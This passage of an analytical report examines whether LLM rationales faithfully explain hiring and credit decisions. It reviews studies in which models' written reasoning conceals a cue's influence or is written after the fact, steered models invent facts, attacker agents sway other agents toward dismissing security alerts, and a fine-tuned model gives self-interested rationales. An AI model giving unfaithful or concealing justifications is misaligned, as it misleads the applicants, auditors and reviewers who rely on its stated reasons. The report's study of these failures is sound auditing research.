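The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the cue, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. In a hiring example with invented numbers, the cue is a change in the applicant's name. Under the old name, the model writes about a gap in her experience and gives her a 0.40 probability of an interview. Under the new name, it writes about her leadership. If changing the name but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.45, the direct effect is 0.05. If keeping the old name but inserting the new reasoning raises it to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.20. In this example, most of the name's influence comes through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentions the name.

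Zaman and Srivastava tested this on general-knowledge questions. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In all three small models they tested with this cue, reasoning that didn't mention the professor still made the suggested answer more likely. The sizes of the direct and indirect effects varied with the model, the questions and the type of cue.

They also checked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more attempts. Given 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor cue at least once nearly 90% of the time, while the other two small models did so less than 50% of the time. More attempts hardly helped with cues hidden in metadata or formatting. The LLM that judged whether an explanation mentioned the cue was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated some of their other tests using only explanations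 that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

Their objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as proof that the written reasoning had no effect on the decision, but it is much less reassuring to an auditor looking for discrimination. If an applicant's name changes which strengths the model writes about, the rationale may have produced the decision and still hide the name's influence. A rejected applicant will also receive only one explanation, so it doesn't help her that the model might mention her name in one of 16 attempts.

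### Reasoning that the answer may not need

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, replaced it with filler, or added mistakes. Mendi and Bent later made the first two changes with the group-chat assistant. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need the text, but a changed answer doesn't prove that it did, because the disruption can also change the answer.

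Models that usually give the same answers without their reasoning can still change many of them when the reasoning is replaced with something wrong. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. A hiring model that behaved like this would usually reach the same decision without its explanation, but an error in the explanation could still change the decision.

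Cox and colleagues also trained probes on the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The probes predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly on the anachronism questions and on judgments about acceptable social behaviour, where written reasoning helped accuracy least (AUROCs of at least 0.988). They predicted it less well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most (0.69 to 0.88).

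When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the answers often flipped, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new answers. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Because the researchers kept pushing at every token while the model was writing, the result shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model had made a final decision before it began writing. The largest of the five models had 9 billion parameters, and a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested separately rarely changed its answer.

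Karvonen and Marks suspect that models can easily write a plausible justification after the fact when screening CVs, but that harder tasks force them to use their reasoning. That fits the results of Cox and colleagues, but nobody in these studies ran the probes on hiring decisions.

Activation patching is a more direct way to test whether a model uses its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran each question with and without a chain of thought. They then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. Apart from some adjustments for very small values, their score is

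`(fall at reasoning tokens − fall at control tokens) / (sum of the two falls)`

with negative values set to zero. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching the control positions lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. A score near zero means that the reasoning positions mattered no more than others at that layer.

Averaged over layers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.000 and Microsoft's phi-4 scored 0.007. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which is much smaller than phi-4 and trained specifically to reason, scored 0.082. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe near-zero cases as possible bypass, in which the model writes plausible reasoning but reaches its answer some other way. They explain that a zero can't prove bypass, because by a late layer the model may already have copied what it needed from the reasoning to other positions, which the patch doesn't change.

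These comparisons used only 20 prompts per model. The results table also gives identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, two unrelated models, which looks like a copying error. The method is promising, but these scores are too preliminary to show which models use their reasoning.

### Editing the model's activations

Access to activations can also help reduce a bias. Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in the activations that separates applications associated with one race from those associated with another, and did the same for gender. They averaged the activations for each group, took the difference, and rescaled it to get a direction *u* of length 1. The dot product *v · u* measures how far an activation *v* points in that direction. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure, the edit is

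`new v = v − (v · u − b) × u`

If the averages are 5 for White-associated applications and 3 for Black-associated ones, *b* is 4. The edit sets every application's value in that direction to 4 and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every token and layer while the model was running.

In the four open models, this typically cut the bias to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. In some CVs, the only demographic information was membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black institutions, and the edit greatly reduced that preference too.

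The edit had little effect on the general knowledge of most models. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that pays to use a closed model doesn't have.

### A paired test that needs only labels

Suppose a decision-only model returns INTERVIEW or REJECT, and an auditor sends it 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except for the name. These results are invented:

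| | Name B: INTERVIEW | Name B: REJECT |
|---|---|---|
| **Name A: INTERVIEW** | 200 | 60 |
| **Name A: REJECT** | 30 | 710 |

In 910 pairs, the name made no difference to the label. Of the other 90, 60 favoured name A and 30 favoured name B. If the system had no overall preference between the names, each of these 90 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 45 on each side. McNemar's statistic, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, measures how far the results depart from that:

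`(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10`

The interview rate is 26% for name A and 23% for name B, a gap of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 4.9). A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time.

This is strong evidence that changing the name changes how the system treats applications like these. But the result applies to only two names, and the model might be reacting to the age or social class they suggest, or to how common they are. The auditor would have to repeat the test with many names before concluding that the system favors one race.

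McNemar's statistic also detects an effect only when one name is favoured more often than the other. If 45 pairs had favoured each name, the statistic would be zero even though 90 decisions changed with the name. That could happen if a system favoured men for some jobs and women for others, so the auditor should also break the results down by job.

An auditor who tests many features needs a stricter threshold, because some will look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of features they test. With 50 features, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the invented result, at 0.16%, would no longer count as a detection.

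The auditor can learn much less from the test about one person. Of the 770 applications that the system rejected under name B, it would have selected 60 for an interview under name A. If a rejected applicant with name B has an application like those in the test, there is about an 8% chance that the name changed her result. The auditor can learn more by rerunning that applicant's application under name A. If the system always makes the same decision for the same input and the decision changes, the name made the difference between rejection and an interview. If the system samples its decisions, the auditor has to run both versions many times and compare how often each one leads to an interview.

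If the label stays at REJECT, the name alone didn't cause the rejection, but she still doesn't know what did. As with the missing facts in Jev's triage cases, the auditor can test only the features that someone thinks of. Any legal duty to give her reasons is a separate matter.

The test is more sensitive when the model returns probabilities. Suppose the system interviews anyone who scores at least 0.50. If changing the name lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.80, the label stays the same, but if it lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes from interview to rejection. An auditor who sees only labels would miss the larger change.

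### Logs that contain a reason for another decision

Even a company that keeps every rationale may have a misleading record. A log can pair a decision with a reason the model wrote for the opposite decision, or one it wrote afterward to fit the decision.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, ran into this problem in an experiment on security alerts. Groups of agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss an alert. Each agent wrote an answer followed by a one-sentence reason. The software sampled the action separately from the written answer, using the model's probabilities for the two options.

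Suppose an agent gives dismissing an alert a probability of 0.6 and writes a sentence in favour of dismissal. Because the action is drawn separately from the agent's stated probabilities, it will still be escalation 40% of the time. In those cases, a log of both outputs would show that the agent argued for dismissal but escalated the alert. A reader might mistake this for deception or confusion, but it would come from how the experimenters sampled the actions.

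In runs where agents could see each other's reasons, the action contradicted the generated rationale in 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions. The software discarded these rationales. It then asked the model for a new reason that fitted the action in 11.0% of all decisions, and left the reason empty in 16.2%. The contradiction rate was 3.3% in runs that hid the reasons from other agents, so 27.2% is not a general rate for language models.

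A regenerated reason looks like an ordinary one, but it was written to justify an action that a random draw had already selected. Checking that the reason matches the action won't expose this, because the software made sure they match.

The replaced reasons also reached other agents, which kept their recent partners' explanations in memory. In one test, three attackers that always argued for dismissal raised the honest agents' average probability of dismissal by 21 points when honest reasons were hidden. When those reasons were visible, the probability fell by 2 points. In another test with a different alert and six attackers, sharing genuine reasons again weakened the attackers' influence, but also made the agents more willing to dismiss the alert even without an attack. As a result, the group reached a sustained majority for dismissal an average of 39 rounds earlier than when it saw random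 words of the same length.

A hiring system could have the same fault if one component sampled or adjusted the decision and another wrote the rationale. An auditor could catch it only if the log included the model's original output, the probabilities, the final action and how the software chose it. The log would also have to mark each rationale as original, regenerated or missing, and record whether the model wrote it before or after the decision. Without these details, an auditor might count thousands of matching rationales as evidence of consistency when the software had replaced the ones that didn't match.

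## Credit refusals and the reasons the law requires

A rejected borrower usually has a legal right to an explanation, while a rejected job applicant may never learn why the employer turned her down. American and European rules require different things, so a model's written rationale may help a lender comply with one rule but be useless for another.

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks a bank for a $12,000 loan. She earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,350 of it, or 45%, on existing debts. She missed two payments in the past two years and started her job five months ago. Given her file, a decision-only model assigns APPROVE a probability of 0.38. The bank refuses every application below 0.50, so it refuses hers.

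### The notice an American lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. The bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the woman its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells her how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule for the second kind of notice, which gives her 60 days to ask for the reasons and the bank 30 days to answer.

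The notice has to give the principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, the bank can't just say that she didn't meet its internal standards or that her score was too low, so sending her the 0.38 isn't enough.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that might puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But the lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that counted against her. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

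ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes what appears to be a real case in which a bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with strong credit and enough income, because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason, since neither was the actual one, and suggests a phrase about the continuation or stability of income. A model asked to explain the refusal might well write "insufficient income", and it could write any of the three convincingly. Models often leave real influences out of their rationales, as the hiring tests showed, so the bank would have to check the reason before sending it.

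The commentary also doesn't fit LLMs very well. It covers scoring systems, which give points for each factor, and judgmental systems, where the reasons must relate to what the person deciding actually reviewed. A model that reads a whole file and returns one probability gives no points and isn't a person. The commentary's rule for lenders that combine scoring with human judgment does carry over easily, and it requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model alone refused the woman in Ohio, a loan officer can't read her file afterwards and send the reasons the officer would have given.

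### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once took the position, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't pick a reason from the checklist in the agency's sample forms if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused credit.

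Neither circular is still in effect, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but said it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

Withdrawing the circulars had a limited effect because they interpreted the duty to give reasons and did not create it. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary still require accurate reasons, and none of them exempts complicated models. Lenders and applicants did lose a plain federal statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice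 on how to do so.

The CFPB also revised Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list the notice rules among the core changes. One of those changes ends liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule. A gap in approval rates is no longer enough by itself to establish liability under the regulation, so an applicant who suspects discrimination now depends more on learning why she was refused.

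States can require more than federal law does. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado will let consumers correct inaccurate data after an adverse automated decision and request human review where that is commercially reasonable. A federal notice can satisfy the state's disclosure rule if it also contains what state law requires. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

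### The same refusal in the European Union

If the woman lived in Vienna, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their explicit consent. If a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, she can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

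A company can't necessarily avoid these rules by splitting the work with another company. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied only a probability score, and another company had refused credit based on it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose model returns only a probability of repayment could legally be making the decision, even if a bank employee enters it.

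The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the applicant can learn. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment the operator used had found her not creditworthy.

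An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied", including which of her data it had used. A formula or a description of every step wouldn't be concise or clear enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

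If the two results really didn't match, the company also had to explain why. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would decide how much CK could see. The applicant therefore gets an explanation she can understand, and a regulator or judge may see the evidence needed to test it.

A rationale from the model attributing the refusal to the woman's debts wouldn't be enough here, even if it were true. She wouldn't learn from it that a model scored her file, which data the bank gave the model, or that the bank refused everyone who scored below 0.50. The bank knows all of this without a rationale from the model.

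### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't require reasons for decisions, so a model that outputs only decisions can comply as easily as one that also writes a rationale for each one.

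Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law doesn't already give them the same right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to fully automated decisions.

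The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed many of these duties. The start date for high-risk obligations moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the delayed uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one cause of the compliance problems that led to the amendment.

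Article 12 is one of the delayed obligations. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because it depends on the high-risk classification but is in the chapter on market surveillance, not the one on high-risk systems. The GDPR rights already apply.

| Rule | What the lender must provide | Would a model's rationale be enough? | Could a decision-only model comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors that drove the refusal | Only if the lender has checked that it names them | Yes, if the lender can identify the factors another way |
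| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | An intelligible account of the procedure actually applied | No, because it leaves out most of the procedure | Yes, if the lender writes the account |
| AI Act Article 12 | Automatic records of events | No | Yes |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not, though it may help with the second part | Yes, if the lender can identify the main elements |

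For credit, Article 12 doesn't list every item a log must contain, so a compliant log might omit something an auditor needs to reproduce the refusal in Vienna, such as the 0.50 threshold.

American lenders have a different record-keeping problem if their model reasons before it decides. Regulation B generally requires them to keep, for 25 months, written or recorded information used in evaluating a consumer's application. That arguably includes a chain of thought, so a bank that deletes the reasoning as soon as the model decides may be taking a legal risk.

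### How a lender can produce reason codes

A reason code is a short, standard phrase for a factor that counted against an applicant, such as "debt payments relative to income". Lenders used reason codes long before LLMs existed. The CFPB's commentary accepts two ways of choosing them from a scorecard, which gives points for each factor. A lender can report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who scored at or just above the pass mark or of all applicants.

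Suppose the bank in Ohio used a scorecard with a pass mark of 165, and the woman scored 120:

| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 45 | 60 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she falls furthest short on debt (25 points) and time in the job (20). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on missed payments (35) and debt (30). A notice with two reasons would leave out missed payments under the first method and time in the job under the second. The commentary accepts both methods, so the lender's choice of comparison partly determines which reasons count as "principal".

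The decision-only model gives no points, but the bank can rerun her application with different facts. In these invented results, the bank changes her debt payments to 35% of income, her missed payments to none, and her time in the job to two years:

```
application as submitted             0.38
lower debt                           0.53
no missed payments                   0.47
longer in job                        0.44
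lower debt + no missed payments      0.62
lower debt + longer in job           0.57
no missed payments + longer in job   0.56
all three                            0.68
```

A counterfactual reason code identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. Lowering her debt is the only single change that does this. If the bank tries smaller reductions and finds that the probability reaches 0.50 when debt payments are 37% of income, it can tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been $1,110 a month instead of $1,350. This is the kind of information the CJEU suggested might be enough for CK, and the bank could find it using only labels.

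Feature attribution instead divides the total change among the factors. One common method, Shapley values, makes the changes one at a time in every possible order:

`share for a factor = average rise in probability when that factor changes`

Three changes can be made in six possible orders. Lowering the debt raises the probability by 0.15 in three of them, 0.13 in one and 0.12 in two, an average of about 0.14. The average is about 0.10 for missed payments and 0.06 for time in the job. The three averages add up to the 0.30 difference between the original application and the one with all three changes. The bank could list the three codes on the notice from the largest average to the smallest.

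Regulation B's commentary also allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard methods. It isn't obvious how a bank would show this for a model that has no points to compare. The bank could calculate the shares for many applicants and compare the woman's with the average, but a regulator might not accept that.

### Where reason codes go wrong

The counterfactual code misses a second route to approval. Neither removing the missed payments nor giving her two years in the job would have been enough alone, but both together would have raised her score to 0.56. A bank that tests one change at a time would tell her only about the debt.

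Someone also has to choose the replacement values. If the bank had tested debt payments of 40% instead of 35%, the probability might have risen only to about 0.46, and no single change would have reversed the refusal. The edited file may also contradict itself. If the bank changes her time in the job from five months to two years but leaves in a letter from her employer that gives the real start date, the model may react to the contradiction.

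The most serious problem is a factor that nobody tests. Suppose a branch employee wrote in the applicant's file that she "seemed unsure what the loan was for", and that deleting this note would raise the probability to 0.58, more than any single change the bank tried. The bank's calculations would all be correct, but its notice would cite her debt and omit what may have been the main reason.

A written rationale can help here, because if it mentions the note, the bank knows to delete the note and run the application again. But the bank can't rule out that the note affected the decision just because the rationale omits it.

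A lender can avoid some of these problems by having the model only rate each factor separately, then using a scorecard to turn the ratings into points and total them. The lender could take the reason codes from the points that produced the refusal, much as an auditor can redo the sum in Liu and colleagues' system. Nobody would know why the model rated the applicant's job history as it did, but Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain that. The scorecard would have to make the decision, though. If the lender kept deciding with the original model and ran the scorecard only to produce reasons, the codes would describe a system that hadn't made the decision.

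### Whether a reason written afterwards still counts

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, defend using rationales even if the model writes them after deciding. They describe accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to others, who can question and judge it. People can't inspect what went on inside the actor, so they judge its explanation. An auditor can treat the model as a "proxy actor" and judge its rationales in the same way. This lets the auditor learn which values the model appeals to, even if a rationale doesn't show how the model reached its decision.

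Their experiment gives this some support. They trained three models on moral rules of thumb drawn from Reddit or on reversed, self-interested versions, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to expose favouritism at work. Without further instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of its rationales and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the reversed rules, 85% of its rationales (17 of 20) appealed to self-interest, which is striking even with only 20 responses in each condition. The phrase "protect reputation" also appeared in nearly 10% of that model's outputs in such contexts. If a lender's model started giving rationales like these, someone should check how it was trained, whether or not any one rationale was faithful.

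The rationales were less useful for tracing the cause. A prompt that encouraged self-interest produced the same 85% in the original model, without further training. A prompt that encouraged honesty and fairness made all three versions of LLaMA, including the one trained on the reversed rules, cite moral principles every time. An auditor who read only those rationales would have found no sign of that training. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a consistent justification for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one.

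The objection to their argument is that a model's account binds nobody. The model can't correct the woman's record, compensate her or face a penalty, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that calling it a proxy actor doesn't make it a legal person. Regulation B puts the duty on the creditor, the GDPR on the company that controls the data, and Article 86 on the organisation using the system. A sentence about debt in the model's log doesn't commit any of them to that reason, but once the bank puts it in a notice, the woman can ask why other people with the same debts got loans, and a regulator can ask the bank to prove that debt was the reason.

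A bank that adopts a reason becomes answerable for it, but the reason may still be false. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK an explanation, and the CJEU still held that the company had to explain how it reached the result that was actually used against her. The accountability argument is therefore a good reason to make lenders explain their refusals, but not to make the model write the explanation. A loan officer could write it from reason codes that the bank has tested, and the bank would be just as responsible for it.

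## People who review decisions with and without a rationale

A bank may ask a loan officer to check its model's refusals before notifying applicants. The officer could see each decision alone or with a written rationale. The rationale might help the officer notice that the model misread a payslip, but it might also make the officer more likely to accept a wrong refusal. Experiments have found both effects, the harmful one more often.

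### Appropriate reliance

Reviewers rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right decisions and reject its wrong ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the reviewer throws away a correct decision |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error goes through | Appropriate rejection: the reviewer catches the error |

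An overall agreement rate combines the two cells on the left, so it can't show whether a reviewer is careful or just agreeable. Accuracy can mislead too. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, reviewers keep a share *K* of its right answers and they correct a share *R* of its wrong ones, then

`reviewed accuracy = a × K + (1 − a) × R`

Suppose the model is right about 70% of loan applications, and adding a rationale makes the officer accept 10 percentage points more of its right decisions and 10 points more of its wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, although the officer catches fewer errors. Researchers therefore have to report *K* and *R* separately to find out whether a rationale helps people catch mistakes.

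### Logic questions where explanations helped

The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students in science and engineering ten hard logic questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. All the students saw its answers and earned money for each question they got right. The four groups of 20 students differed in what else they saw.

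| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| A probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation based on a commercial study guide | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations gave 48 more correct answers, out of 200, than students who saw only its predictions. The reported rates imply that 32 of the 48 came from keeping the model's right answers and 16 from correcting its wrong ones. Blanket acceptance of the model's answers can't explain this gain, because it would have led to fewer corrections. The students with explanations were also the only group to beat the model's own score of 60%, but they still failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers they saw.

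There is less evidence on error-catching than on accuracy, because it comes from just four questions that the model got wrong. The paper also gives the same test statistics for both, which looks like a copying mistake, so it isn't clear that the difference in error-catching was statistically significant. Since no group worked without the model, the experiment can't show how many of these questions the students would have got right alone.

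The explanations the students read also differed from an ordinary rationale, because the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, including the ones it didn't choose. When the model was wrong, a student who doubted its answer could therefore compare what it wrote about that answer with what it wrote about the correct one. In the kettle case, the equivalent would be telling the supervisor how both the 30-day and 90-day rules apply to the purchase, instead of arguing only for refusal.

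### Picture puzzles where they didn't

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with RAVEN puzzles, in which a person picks the picture that completes a grid of shapes. One hundred students each attempted ten puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, while the four groups that saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference.

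Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors on these puzzles, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The differences in correction rates among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the format may not be the cause of the difference.

In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. Some of the explanations were heatmaps, so the result isn't only about prose, but it shows why asking reviewers whether an explanation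 helped is a poor test.

### More acceptance, no more accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 decisions, using a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o for each. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prompts told GPT-4o to give its prediction before its explanation, as in set-up B of the refund example, so the explanations were after-the-fact rationales.

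None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed GPT-4o's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so a uniform increase in acceptance should have raised accuracy slightly. An exploratory analysis suggests it didn't because many of the additional predictions people accepted were wrong.

The extremely persuasive explanation didn't lead to the most acceptance, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. People also took longer to decide with it, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. About 30% of the people who saw a prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who read a persuasive one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

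*Do Language Models Help or Harm?* describes a similar pattern when people identified dog breeds with an AI's help. Everyone saw a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI, and in some trials they also saw a narrative by GPT-4o. The narratives raised people's confidence but not their overall accuracy, and people accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw a narrative.

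### Screening proposals against the clock

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. They recruited 72 experts and 156 students to screen 48 proposals from a health equity competition. Screeners either worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or saw the recommendation with a rationale. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each proposal.

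| Screeners' agreement with GPT-4 | Working alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

People who didn't see GPT-4's recommendation reached the same conclusion 54% of the time. Most of the increase in agreement came from showing the recommendation alone, and adding the rationale increased agreement slightly more when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal.

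These figures don't show whether the screeners made better decisions. A proposal has no correct label, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel (four people, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*). In a conference version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone, but that rationales produced no improvement over bare recommendations.

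In a 2026 revision, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Screeners who read the rationales made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the model's advice. They also turned down substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced, though Wright gives no figure. The versions differ on whether an AI with rationales beats people working alone, but in both, the rationale added nothing useful to the recommendation.

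### When models stand in for the reviewers

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, also conclude that good explanations can fail to help, but they tested this only on language models, not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then read the narratives and made 2,730 judgments, such as how large the forecast's error was or how the forecast would change with different inputs.

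The narratives didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. In one test, the researchers gave the judges a narrative about the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. The last two figures didn't differ significantly, which suggests that the presence of text affected confidence more than its content did. However, the increase from no narrative to the wrong one narrowly missed significance.

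In another test, the researchers corrupted the inputs so that the forecasts were unreliable. The judges noticed this 30% of the time without a narrative and 15% with one. With normal inputs, they correctly called the forecast reliable 95.0% of the time without a narrative and 98.3% with one. The narratives seem to have made the judges more likely to answer "reliable" in both cases, which becomes harmful when the forecasts are wrong. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, but they can't show that with their data.

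### Why the results differ

The LSAT questions may differ from most of the other tasks in that a reader can check an argument about a logic question using only what is on the page. By contrast, when a model explains that a student will pass because she studies five to ten hours a week, the reader can confirm the hours but not the prediction.

The screening experiment supports this account better than a comparison across studies, because it used the same people and the same model throughout. MIT Solve's staff regarded three of their criteria as objective, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two as subjective, including whether the proposal was worth an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, the rationale made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation. The rationale made no significant difference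 when the grounds were objective. Screeners who clicked around the application more were also more likely to override an objective rejection, particularly when they had a rationale, although they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

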